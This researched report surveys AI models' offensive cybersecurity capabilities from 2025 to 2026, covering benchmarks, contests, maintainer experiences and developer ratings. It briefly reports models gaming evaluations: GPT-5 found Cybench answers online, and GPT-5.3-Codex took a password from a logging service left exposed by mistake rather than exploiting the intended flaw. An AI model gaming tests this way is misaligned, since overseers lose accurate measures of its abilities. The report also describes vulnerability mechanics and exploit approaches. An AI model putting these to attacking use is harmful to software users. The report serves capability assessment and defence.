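Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan AI, ran the experiment missing from XBOW's post, on a different target. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* describes how they tested agents and ten professionals on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. They ran GPT-5 in their own agent (ARTEMIS), OpenAI's coding agent (Codex) and a simpler academic scaffold (CyAgent). The total score increases with the severity and technical difficulty of the flaws found. The last column gives results on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges.

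| Agent running GPT-5 | Reports | Valid | Total score on the network | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | 48.6% |
| Codex | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | not tested |
| CyAgent | 5 | 80% | 19.4 | 45.9% |

GPT-5's score on the network was nearly three times as high in the best agent as in the worst. It outscored half of the professionals when run in ARTEMIS, but in CyAgent it had the lowest score of any participant that found anything. This was partly because ARTEMIS kept working for longer. Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours, while ARTEMIS, which summarizes its progress, clears its context and resumes, worked for the full ten hours that counted.

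On Cybench, the choice of agent made almost no difference. The two percentages are consistent with 18 and 17 successes out of 37 challenges. Lin and colleagues had expected this, because ARTEMIS helps a model plan and keep going but doesn't teach it anything about security, and a short puzzle on one machine needs little planning. A developer that measures the effect of scaffolding on such puzzles could therefore conclude that it hardly matters. The puzzle scores also need some care, because the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, identified three instances in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench challenge by finding the answer online.

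The university study also suggests that a model's lead in one agent need not carry over to another. A second version of ARTEMIS used several models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the detailed work. It scored 95.2, far above the GPT-5 version, and 82% of its reports were valid. In XBOW's agent, GPT-5 had easily beaten a mixture that included the same Claude model. The ARTEMIS scores come from individual runs on one network, so luck may account for some of the difference.

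Palisade Research got strong results from GPT-5 with hardly any scaffold. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes entering the model in three live capture-the-flag contests by pasting the challenges into ChatGPT or using Codex. The organizers had written new challenges, so GPT-5 could not have memorized the solutions. It placed 25th of 368 teams at ASIS, one of the year's hardest contests, and in about the top tenth at the other two.

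In one challenge, a service encrypted messages three times with three short keys. Guessing all three keys together would have taken around 2^78 operations. GPT-5 found a message that cancelled out the effect of the first key. This let it recover the other two keys by matching two lists of guesses, then attack the first key alone. The work fell to about 2^28 operations, which take a few minutes on an ordinary computer.

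People still helped a little, by showing ChatGPT the error message when a solution failed. The three solutions that Reworr and colleagues describe in detail came from GPT-5 Pro, which uses extra computing power to follow several lines of reasoning at once. OpenAI's cyber results did not include that version. A contest ranking also depends on the strength of the other teams, many of which solve very little, so 25th place does not contradict a score of 27% on OpenAI's challenges. The ranking does make it harder to consider GPT-5's hacking ability modest.

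GPT-5's results also depended on its settings. *CyberGym* (2025) tests whether an agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description and the unpatched code. GPT-5 reproduced 7.7% of them with thinking mode off and 22.0% with it on, while thinking mode helped Claude Sonnet 4 only slightly.

### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI seems never to have answered XBOW publicly, but one of its own products soon provided similar evidence. On 30 October the company announced Aardvark, a GPT-5 agent that reads a project's code, looks for vulnerabilities and tries to trigger each one in an isolated copy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the agent had found numerous flaws in open-source projects, ten of which had received CVE numbers, and 92% of the known and deliberately planted flaws in a set of test projects. Aardvark had been running for several months by then, so OpenAI may have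 seen some of these results around the time it released GPT-5.

In November OpenAI added CVE-Bench, a test much closer to XBOW's work, in which a model must find and exploit real flaws in web applications. OpenAI ran it without giving the model the source code or a description of the flaw. The new model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, scored 76% on capture-the-flag challenges, up from GPT-5's 27%. OpenAI attributed much of the gain to compaction, which lets the model condense its earlier work and continue after its context window fills. OpenAI let it use up to ten windows in the cyber tests.

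Irregular tested the same model without fully using compaction and found it no better than GPT-5, perhaps slightly worse. On the firm's enlarged set of challenges, the newer model solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. OpenAI and Irregular used different challenges, but the contrast suggests that much of the improvement OpenAI measured came from letting the model work longer. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group again judged the model to be below High. It also recommended harder cyber tests and continued efforts to ensure that outside testers could bring out the models' abilities.

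On 10 December OpenAI announced that it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach High. XBOW kept testing OpenAI's models in its agent, including GPT-5.5 the following April (XBOW, 2026).

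## Mid-2025 to January 2026: contests, benchmarks and maintainers count new flaws

Heelan's discovery in the Linux kernel showed that o3 could find a certain kind of vulnerability, but one success is weak evidence of how often a model succeeds or how much each flaw costs to find. In mid-2025 a US government contest and a university benchmark began to provide those figures. The maintainers of curl and OpenSSL, which much of the internet depends on, also described which AI-assisted reports had turned out to be correct.

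### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Each team built a system that had to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. In *SoK* (2026), Zhang, Park and colleagues examined the code and results of all seven finalists. Their group includes contest organizers and members of the winning team. In the final, the systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. About 94% of the spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025), the final began in late June 2025, before GPT-5 came out, and the systems had almost no internet access except to approved commercial models.

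The organizers planted 63 flaws in real C and Java programs. They wrote most of the flaws for the contest, so that models could not have memorized them. For 30 of the flaws, the systems received the code change that introduced the flaw. The other 33 could be anywhere in a project. To prove it had found a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave.

Most teams ran two kinds of search side by side, one of which was fuzzing with help from a language model. The model read the code that receives the fuzzer's inputs, worked out the expected format, and wrote a Python script to generate good starting inputs. If random changes could not get the fuzzer past a check, some systems asked the model for an input that would pass it.

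The other search began with the code. Language models and static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, listed suspicious places and discarded the unlikely ones. An agent with a debugger then tried to trigger each remaining flaw. Three teams split this job between two agents, one to find a way to reach the suspicious code and one to make it fail. Five teams passed the agents' failed inputs to the fuzzer, because a small random change might make an input that had almost worked cause a crash.

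The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The agency first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number. No single system came close to the combined total, and Buttercup, which placed second, found 28 flaws and patched 19, according to NYU's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big*.

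The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18, six in C programs and 12 in Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects. Every team found at least one. DARPA (2024) had reported one such flaw at the 2024 semifinal, in SQLite.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost of one successful submission, which could be a crashing input, a patch, a verdict on a warning or a bundle of these. The teams spent $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. At $152 each, that would cover about 2,360 successes, so many must have been repeats. One team alone submitted more than 1,200 inputs for the same flaw. Dividing the total by the 72 different flaws in DARPA's count, planted and real, gives about $5,000 per flaw, not counting two years of engineering. That is modest for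 a serious flaw in important software, but over 30 times DARPA's per-task figure.

### What the language models added to fuzzing

Zhang and colleagues ran basic fuzzing on all 63 planted flaws under laboratory conditions to find out which were hard. It found 34 of them. It caught 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, whose inputs often need a more elaborate structure.

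The contestants found 22 flaws that basic fuzzing had missed, about 40% of their total. Zhang and colleagues credit the language models with most of this gain, partly because three teams that added little besides the models to basic fuzzing found several of these flaws. Some of the programs decode or decompress an input before it reaches the faulty code, and random changes usually ruin the encoding. A model can read the decoding function and write an input that decodes correctly. The systems failed when this took several cryptographic steps, because the models' small errors accumulated.

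The systems had received the relevant code change for 15 of those 22 flaws, so the models were most useful when someone had already narrowed the search, as in Big Sleep's SQLite work. With more time or better starting inputs, the fuzzer might also have found some of the 22 by itself.

The final ranking is a poor guide to how well each team used its models. Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than Buttercup, largely because its system kept running. Buttercup and the third-placed system stalled partway through, probably after about a terabyte of compiled files from the network analysis program Wireshark filled their disks.

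The contest included a small test of whether a system should trust a model's judgement. The organizers sent out 13 static-analysis warnings, eight of them valid. Two teams that relied mainly on a language model's judgement got ten and nine right, but a team that called every warning valid would have got eight. Three other teams mostly waited for a crashing input that matched a warning before answering. They gave only 16 answers between them, and 14 were right.

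Passing the tests is weaker evidence of a good patch than a crash is of a flaw. When Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two general-purpose patching agents, experts rejected 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's. All of them had passed the automatic checks, but some only suppressed the crash.

### CyberGym's known and unknown flaws

*CyberGym*, from the University of California, Berkeley, contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. For each one, an agent receives a description, typically about 24 words long, and the pre-patch code, typically about 390,000 lines. It has to write an input that crashes the old version but not the patched one. The second condition shows that the agent has triggered the described flaw rather than another.

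The benchmark first appeared in June 2025, and a later version of the paper added GPT-5. Without extended thinking, Claude Sonnet 4 did best, reproducing 17.9% of the flaws. With thinking on, GPT-5 reproduced 22.0% of a sample of 300. The older GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% with the descriptions and 3.5% without them. All the flaws came from Google's OSS-Fuzz, so a fuzzer had already found them.

These scores are for models from mid-2025. The developers of Claude, Kimi and GLM have since used CyberGym in their system cards. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer test from the Berkeley group, which covers 920 flaws and requires an agent to find flaws and patch them.

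Four agents running GPT-4.1 scored about the same on CyberGym but solved different tasks. Together they solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best agent alone. A developer that tried only one agent would have seen about half of what the model could do, and comparing the agents' average scores would not have revealed this.

The researchers also found 34 zero-day vulnerabilities, nine of them by accident. Agents trying to reproduce old flaws crashed the patched version instead 759 times. The researchers ran the inputs that caused these crashes on the latest versions of the programs, and 35 still caused crashes. After removing duplicates and tracing the causes by hand, they were left with nine previously unknown flaws, which had existed for an average of 969 days.

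The other 25 came from a deliberate search. The researchers gave agents the current code of 431 projects, with no description of any flaw, and told them to find a way to crash it. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, which revealed 7 new flaws. GPT-5 caused 56, which revealed 22. Both models found four of the same flaws. Both ran in OpenHands, a free general-purpose coding agent, so the results are unusually clean evidence that the newer model was better at finding unknown flaws.

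The result also casts some doubt on Irregular's conclusion about GPT-5 and "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities, because GPT-5 found vulnerabilities in projects that Google fuzzes continuously. However, it wrote only crashing inputs, not exploits, and the yield was low, at 22 flaws from 1,748 programs. When the researchers wrote up the work, maintainers had patched ten of the 34 flaws and four had CVE numbers.

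### curl's maintainers and the worthless reports

curl transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in May 2025 that the project had "still not seen a single valid security report done with AI help", in a statement that Willison reproduced. Stenberg began banning people who sent in "AI slop", meaning plausible but worthless machine-written reports.

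Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that, by July, about 20% of the year's reports to curl were slop and about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. He suspected that AI had written many of the other bad reports too. Three or four members of the seven-person team each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. Because about one report in 20 was genuine, the team spent at least 30 hours reviewing reports for each genuine vulnerability. Most members did not work on curl full time.

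In August, Google's Big Sleep team reported a vulnerability in curl. Stenberg (2025), in *A new breed of analyzers*, called this the first accurate security report to the project that seemed to have used AI, but he could not tell how much people had contributed. The next month, the security researcher Joshua Rogers reported a flaw in curl's support for an old login method. That part of the program was already broken, so an attacker could not have reached the flaw, and the maintainers deleted the code.

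Rogers then sent them a list of more than 200 possible problems, most of which he had found with ZeroPath, a commercial AI code scanner. Rogers explained in *Retrospective* that he had also tested most of the competing products, and that he chose curl because of its well-known complaints about slop. Stenberg and a colleague went through the list in a couple of days and made about 50 fixes. They considered many of the other items too minor to fix, or disagreed with them, but found few completely wrong. Further lists from Rogers and from Stanislav Fort of the security firm AISLE brought the total to over 400.

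ZeroPath (2025) reported nearly 170 curl issues fixed with its tool by 21 October. Most were ordinary bugs, such as memory leaks. One of the more serious concerned TFTP, a simple protocol for transferring files. A TFTP client should accept data only from the server port that first answered it. curl did not check this, so somebody on the same network could have inserted false data into a transfer. This causes no crash, so a fuzzer would not detect it. Finding the flaw requires knowing the protocol's rules and seeing that curl did not follow them.

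ZeroPath also read the source directly, an advantage that had little to do with reasoning. Older analysis tools need a working build of the program, and curl can be built in so many ways that nobody can analyse them all. ZeroPath therefore covered code that other tools had barely examined, which Stenberg thought was one of the main reasons it had found so much. He described the new tools as an evolution, not a revolution, and pointed out that curl normally fixes several hundred bugs per release.

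In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg estimated that three AI tools, including ZeroPath's and AISLE's, had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVEs. By those figures, roughly one fix in twenty involved a published vulnerability.

### Twelve flaws in OpenSSL

On 27 January 2026 the developers of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts a large share of internet traffic, published 12 vulnerabilities. The firm AISLE announced that its analyser had found all of them and quoted OpenSSL's chief technical officer, Tomáš Mráz, who confirmed that AISLE had reported them. Another researcher independently reported one of them a month after AISLE did.

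OpenSSL rated one flaw High, one Moderate and ten Low (Mraz, 2026, *OpenSSL Security Advisory*). The High flaw affects encrypted messages in the CMS format. Such a message can include a starting value for the encryption, which OpenSSL copied into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it would fit. It did this before checking whether the message was authentic, so an attacker could crash the program without a valid key and might have been able to take it over. The mistake is easy to see once someone points to the right line, but nobody had reported it before.

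Another flaw caused no crash, so running the program and waiting for one would have missed it. One of OpenSSL's encryption routines processes data in 16-byte blocks and handles any remainder separately. On some hardware, it did not advance its position after the full blocks, so it processed the start of the data again and left the last few bytes unencrypted. OpenSSL rated the flaw Low because most software calls the routine in a way that avoids it.

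Fort writes in *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* that three of the 12 OpenSSL flaws dated from between 1998 and 2000. Besides the OpenSSL flaws and five CVEs in curl, he counted more than 100 CVEs that AISLE had received in over 30 other projects by early 2026.

OpenSSL's developers can confirm the flaws and who reported them, but not how AISLE found them. AISLE calls its system autonomous, but says people chose the targets, supervised and improved the system, and reviewed the reports and patches for important projects before sending them. AISLE's researchers supplied or helped write the fixes for five flaws, and OpenSSL's developers wrote the rest.

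In their accounts of this work, neither AISLE nor ZeroPath named the language models it used. They may have used models that anyone could buy or trained their own. The OpenSSL and curl findings are therefore good evidence of what AI-based tools could do by late 2025, but weaker evidence than the CyberGym results of what any particular released model could do.

### Why some reports were so much better

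The table compares how often AI-assisted results held up. What counted as right differs from row to row.

| Results | What counted as right | Share right | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports to curl, first half of 2025, with or without AI | A genuine vulnerability | about 5% | Stenberg |
| Rogers's first list for curl | A problem that the maintainers fixed | about 25% | Stenberg |
| GPT-5's crashes in the open search | A distinct new flaw | 39% (22 of 56) | *CyberGym* |
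| Crashing inputs submitted in the DARPA final | An input that the organizers accepted | 62% for Theori, about 80% or more for most teams | Zhang and colleagues |

AISLE did not publish how many of its candidate flaws in OpenSSL were wrong, so its success rate there can't be calculated. In Heelan's smaller test, about 22% of o3's reports were right, and only Heelan checked them.

Models had improved, since GPT-5 found three times as many new flaws as GPT-4.1 when run in the same agent. But better models cannot explain why some reports to curl were good and others bad, because Stenberg received both kinds in the same months, when anyone could buy access to the leading models.

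Checking explains more of the difference in results. DARPA's contestants and the Berkeley researchers could test each input by running it. ZeroPath's scanner examined each suspected problem a second time before reporting it, although the company did not publish how many it discarded. The people who sent slop to curl evidently skipped this step. The 13 warnings in DARPA's final suggest that a model's unsupported opinion adds little.

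The reporters also had different incentives. curl had offered rewards since 2019, and a worthless report took almost no effort to write. Stenberg added a question about AI use to the submission form, but according to LWN, people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Banned users opened new accounts. Stenberg concluded that the problem was people, not AI, and ended the rewards on 31 January 2026, as he had announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

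The way the reports arrived also mattered. Three quarters of the items on Rogers's first list led to no fix. That ratio would have exhausted curl's team if each item had come as a separate security report for three or four people to investigate. Because the items came as one list from someone the maintainers could question, two people were able to skim it. If they worked eight-hour days, they spent less than an hour on each fix. This worked while only a few skilled people were sending such lists, but in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg recalled that the slop gave way to "high quality chaos" from about March 2026.

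## January to July 2026: developers raise their ratings, and outsiders test the claims

Heelan had used o3 to find a flaw in the Linux kernel but had not tried to exploit it. In January 2026 he tested whether newer models could write exploits. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, both commercially available, wrote working ones. Over the next three months, OpenAI and Anthropic began to describe their own models as capable at hacking, and some outsiders asked whether the companies were now claiming too much.

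### Exploits for QuickJS

The target was QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. Heelan (2026) explains in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that an agent he had built on Opus 4.5 had already found a zero-day vulnerability in it. According to *Anamnesis*, the notes that accompany his code, the exploit-writing agents started with a report on the bug and an input that triggered it, so they didn't have to find or confirm the bug themselves.

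Because the flaw was new, the agents could not look up or remember anyone else's exploit, as Rohlf suspected GPT-4 had done in 2024. They read the source code, ran QuickJS in a debugger and experimented until they could read and change any part of its memory. They then had to use that control to reach a set goal, such as opening a command line or writing a file, despite modern protections Heelan had turned on.

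Heelan set up six scenarios with different goals and protections. He ran each agent ten times with a limit of 30 million tokens per run, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. The agents wrote more than 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four, mostly in under an hour.

In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 had to write text to a file after Heelan had removed QuickJS's file-handling functions and blocked the usual ways around this. The model found a way to do it by chaining seven function calls through code that runs when a program exits. This took 50 million tokens and just over three hours. The successful run cost about $50, or $150 counting the other agents Heelan ran at the same time. He had never seen the approach written down, though he thought professional exploit writers might know it.

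He cautioned that QuickJS has at most a tenth of the code of the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox and is far less complex. He also noted that the agents got past protections by using known gaps, as human exploit writers usually do, rather than by finding new methods.

Software checked every exploit. For one goal, it waited for a network connection that QuickJS cannot normally make, so a connection proved that the exploit had worked. Nobody had to read through false reports, as they had in the o3 experiment, where this was the main burden. Heelan concluded that a group's ability to write exploits would soon depend on how many tokens it could buy, not how many hackers it employed. He was less sure that this would apply to attacks inside a live network, where a mistake can alert the defenders and end the attempt.

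OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2 below its High threshold. QuickJS is a much easier target than the well-defended systems OpenAI had in mind for High, and Heelan had given the model the flaw. His result therefore doesn't contradict the rating, but it shows a released model doing something that capture-the-flag challenges barely test. Heelan himself wrote that such challenges and old vulnerabilities are weak evidence of whether a model can exploit new flaws in hard targets. He wanted developers to use a very large number of tokens attacking the Linux kernel and Firefox, then publish the number of exploits, even if it was zero.

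### OpenAI treats two models as "High"

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and for the first time applied the safeguards that go with a High rating in cybersecurity. The company wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but it treated the model as High because it could not rule this out.

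OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that the attackers had always needed to find advanced exploits, automate an attack from start to finish and work consistently. It tested exploit-finding with professional capture-the-flag challenges, automation with its cyber ranges and consistency with CVE-Bench. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the company's warning threshold on every test, but OpenAI did not publish the thresholds.

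Almost all the evidence of a jump came from the ranges. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on the capture-the-flag challenges, and it scored 90% on CVE-Bench, compared with 87% for the earlier model. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the difference is about three runs in 102. OpenAI had decided against a High rating for GPT-5.2-Codex because the model was not consistent enough. If it based that decision mainly on CVE-Bench, the two models received different ratings despite a very small difference in their scores.

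On the ranges, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, four more than GPT-5.2-Codex. In one of them, a server on an internal network was running a modified program. The model had to detect the modification, find a copy of the program, reverse-engineer it and exploit the server. Earlier models had succeeded only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed. In another scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex skipped the intended flaw and took the password from a logging service that OpenAI had left exposed by mistake. After OpenAI closed that route, the model found the intended flaw.

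A month later, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first general-purpose model that it treated as High. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) repeated that OpenAI could not rule out High and again called the company's results a lower bound. Irregular tested near-final versions of both models before release. The table shows Irregular's results beside those from OpenAI's ranges.

| Test | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
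|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber ranges, scenarios solved | 7 of 11 | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Irregular: attacks on networks | 100% | 68% | 86% | 88% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 80% | 75% | 72% | 73% |
| Irregular: avoiding detection | 53% | 52% | 53% | 48% |
| Irregular: long attack scenarios solved | 1 | not given | 0 | 5 of 11 |

On Irregular's vulnerability challenges, both "High" models did slightly worse than the GPT-5.2 models that OpenAI had rated below that level. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's own coding agent and GPT-5.2 Thinking in a different one, so the scaffold may account for some of the difference. On the long scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none and GPT-5.4 solved five, although GPT-5.4 had scored lower on OpenAI's ranges. The large improvement therefore appears in February on OpenAI's ranges, in March on the long scenarios,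 and not at all on the vulnerability challenges.

The new rating therefore reflects a change in how OpenAI handled doubts about its tests at least as much as a measured change in skill. OpenAI had similar doubts when it rated o3 and GPT-5 below High, but this time it assumed the higher rating because of them. It also conceded that its tests had weaknesses much like those Heelan had described. Capture-the-flag challenges have a scripted solution, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the cyber ranges have no defenders. OpenAI wrote that even excellent scores on every test would not be enough to establish High.

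### What Claude Opus 4.6 found

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the same week as GPT-5.3-Codex and did roughly what Heelan had asked for. On launch day, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at the company reported that the model had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. They had given it a simulated computer with current versions of the projects, ordinary programming tools, debuggers and fuzzers, but no special scaffold or instructions on how to use the tools.

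Anthropic looked mainly for memory flaws because a crash makes these easy to confirm. Opus 4.6 then reviewed the crashes it had produced, removed duplicates and ranked the rest, and people validated each flaw before Anthropic reported it. The company did not say how many candidates it discarded or how much the search cost.

The model first tried fuzzing Ghostscript, a program that handles PDF files, and then reading its code, both without success. Next, it looked through the program's change history and noticed a security fix. Another part of the program used the same function without the fix, and the model wrote a file that used this to crash the program. Big Sleep's developers had set Gemini up to do this kind of search, called variant analysis, in 2024, but here the model chose the method itself.

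Finding another flaw required some knowledge of how GIF compression works. The CGIF library relied on compressed data never being larger than the original. That is nearly always true, but GIF compression builds a table of repeated patterns and has to insert a reset marker when the table is full. Opus 4.6 found that an image could trigger enough resets to make the output larger than the space set aside for it. A fuzzer could miss this flaw even if it ran every line of the code.

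Outsiders could check some of the work. Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks, and Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them high-severity, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Those 14 equal almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic wrote that the model reported the first vulnerability, a use-after-free in the JavaScript engine, after 20 minutes. It later said it had sent Mozilla 112 bugs in total and that all were real. If those included the 22 vulnerabilities, about one bug in five was a security problem.

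### Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview

In March Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was very good at exploiting vulnerabilities, but did not make it generally available. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser.

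In the clearest comparison, Opus 4.6 tried to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine and produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers without security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight, and had a complete exploit by morning.

In February, Anthropic's researchers had written that models might soon search for vulnerabilities faster and on a larger scale than experts. But the company had described exploitation as its best model's weak side only a month before it announced Mythos Preview, which excelled at it. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview for these skills, and that the skills emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security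 Worries*, a newsletter article, said Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks. That is a stronger claim than the company's, since the training could have included such tasks without being aimed at these skills.

Heelan's experiment suggests that the jump was less sudden than Anthropic's numbers imply. Anthropic put Opus 4.6's success rate at developing exploits on its own at close to zero, yet in January the older Opus 4.5 had solved four of Heelan's six scenarios. Anthropic's target, Firefox, is much harder to exploit than Heelan's, QuickJS, which probably explains most of the difference. Even so, the near-zero rate reflects Anthropic's tests more than the model's general ability to develop exploits.

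To search a whole project, Anthropic first had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Anthropic then started a separate agent on each file, beginning with the highest-rated. Each agent read code to look for possible flaws, ran the program to test them, and either wrote a report or concluded that there was no flaw. A final agent judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

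This method uncovered a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver can report to the sender which parts have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. A message that both removes the only gap and adds a new one crashes the system. To do both, one number in the message must pass as lower than one position and higher than a later one. This is possible because positions wrap around like a car's odometer and OpenBSD did not check one end of the range it received, so a number far enough away passes both comparisons.

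Anthropic contracted security professionals to review 198 of the model's vulnerability reports, and they agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. From this, Carlini and colleagues projected that the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws and over a thousand critical ones. Outsiders could check very little of this in April, because maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic was keeping the rest secret. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings so that it could later prove it had them at the time.

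Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organizations so that they could secure their software first. It offered them up to $100 million in credits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they had worried less about the model's skill at finding flaws than about its ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine those into complete attacks.

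Outsiders had reported more skill in o3 and GPT-5 than the developer had. This time the developer announced the skill first, after testing a model that few outsiders could use.

### Small models and the showcased flaws

AISLE, the firm that had found the 12 OpenSSL flaws, quickly challenged the idea that such work needed Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. One flaw was in FreeBSD, another operating system, which copied network data into a fixed-size space without properly checking the data's length. Mythos Preview had built an exploit for this flaw that gave an attacker full control of the machine.

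All eight models Fort tested found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and only OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole chain of reasoning. Kimi K2 got part of the way, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure. Fort concluded that a company's advantage came from the system around the model, which is what AISLE sells.

But Fort had given each model the faulty function and some facts about where the function's data came from. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that this help made the test far easier than Anthropic's. Fort himself had said that he was not testing whether the models could find the flaws in a whole project.

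Anthropic's costs suggest how much searching he had spared them. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but Anthropic could not know in advance which run would succeed, so it paid just under $20,000 for a thousand runs. Those runs also produced several dozen other findings. Someone who already knew where to look could have avoided nearly all of that expense.

Choosing the function also spares a model some of the analysis. A function that copies data without checking its length is dangerous only if no earlier code has checked it. A model given a whole project has to work out whether such a check exists. Fort told the models that the length came straight from the network. They could also guess that something was wrong, since people rarely ask for a security review of one randomly chosen function.

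A reader named Chase Brower gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then tested six models three times on each version. They flagged the faulty version every time, but also flagged the repaired one in 12 of 18 runs. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 never recognized the repair, so a user could not have told from their verdicts whether the flaw was there.

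Fort argued that this made the surrounding system more important, because software can divide a project into functions, send each one to a cheap model and filter the answers. AISLE then built such a tool and reported in *System Over Model* that, using equally small models, it had rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw without being told where to look. The tool also found new FreeBSD bugs that the maintainers confirmed. The new bugs are better evidence than the rediscovery, because the builders knew about the old flaw when they designed the tool.

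None of the small models matched Mythos Preview at exploitation. Mythos Preview's FreeBSD exploit was too large for the available space, so the model delivered it in pieces. When Fort described the space limit and asked for a solution, the small models proposed other ideas, but he did not test whether they worked.

Larger commercially available models did better at finding the showcased flaws. According to Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw and flaws in Botan, an encryption library. Only Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw, and both models had only partial success with flaws in FFmpeg and wolfSSL. Scanning a file cost less than $30, but searching a project with 5,000 files could cost nearly $150,000, so knowing which file to scan was still valuable.

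### GPT-5.5 and the British tests

OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale in April, about two weeks after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. XBOW had early access for a couple of weeks and published its results on 23 April. Ziegler (2026), in *GPT-5.5*, reported that the model missed 10% of the known vulnerabilities in the company's benchmark, compared with 18% for Opus 4.6 and 40% for GPT-5. It did better without seeing a website's source code than GPT-5 did with it. (XBOW's figures from August imply that GPT-5 missed only 21%, so the company had presumably changed the benchmark.)

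Ziegler called GPT-5.5's hacking "Mythos-like", but relied on others' reports about Mythos Preview. XBOW later tested both. In June, Ford (2026) wrote in *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* that GPT-5.5 rivalled Mythos at finding vulnerabilities and was more efficient. He gave no score for Mythos, and he used the post to announce that XBOW was adding GPT-5.5 to its product.

AISI had access to Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI thought would take a person 20 hours. It completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI cautioned that nobody was defending the network and that setting off alarms carried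 no penalty.

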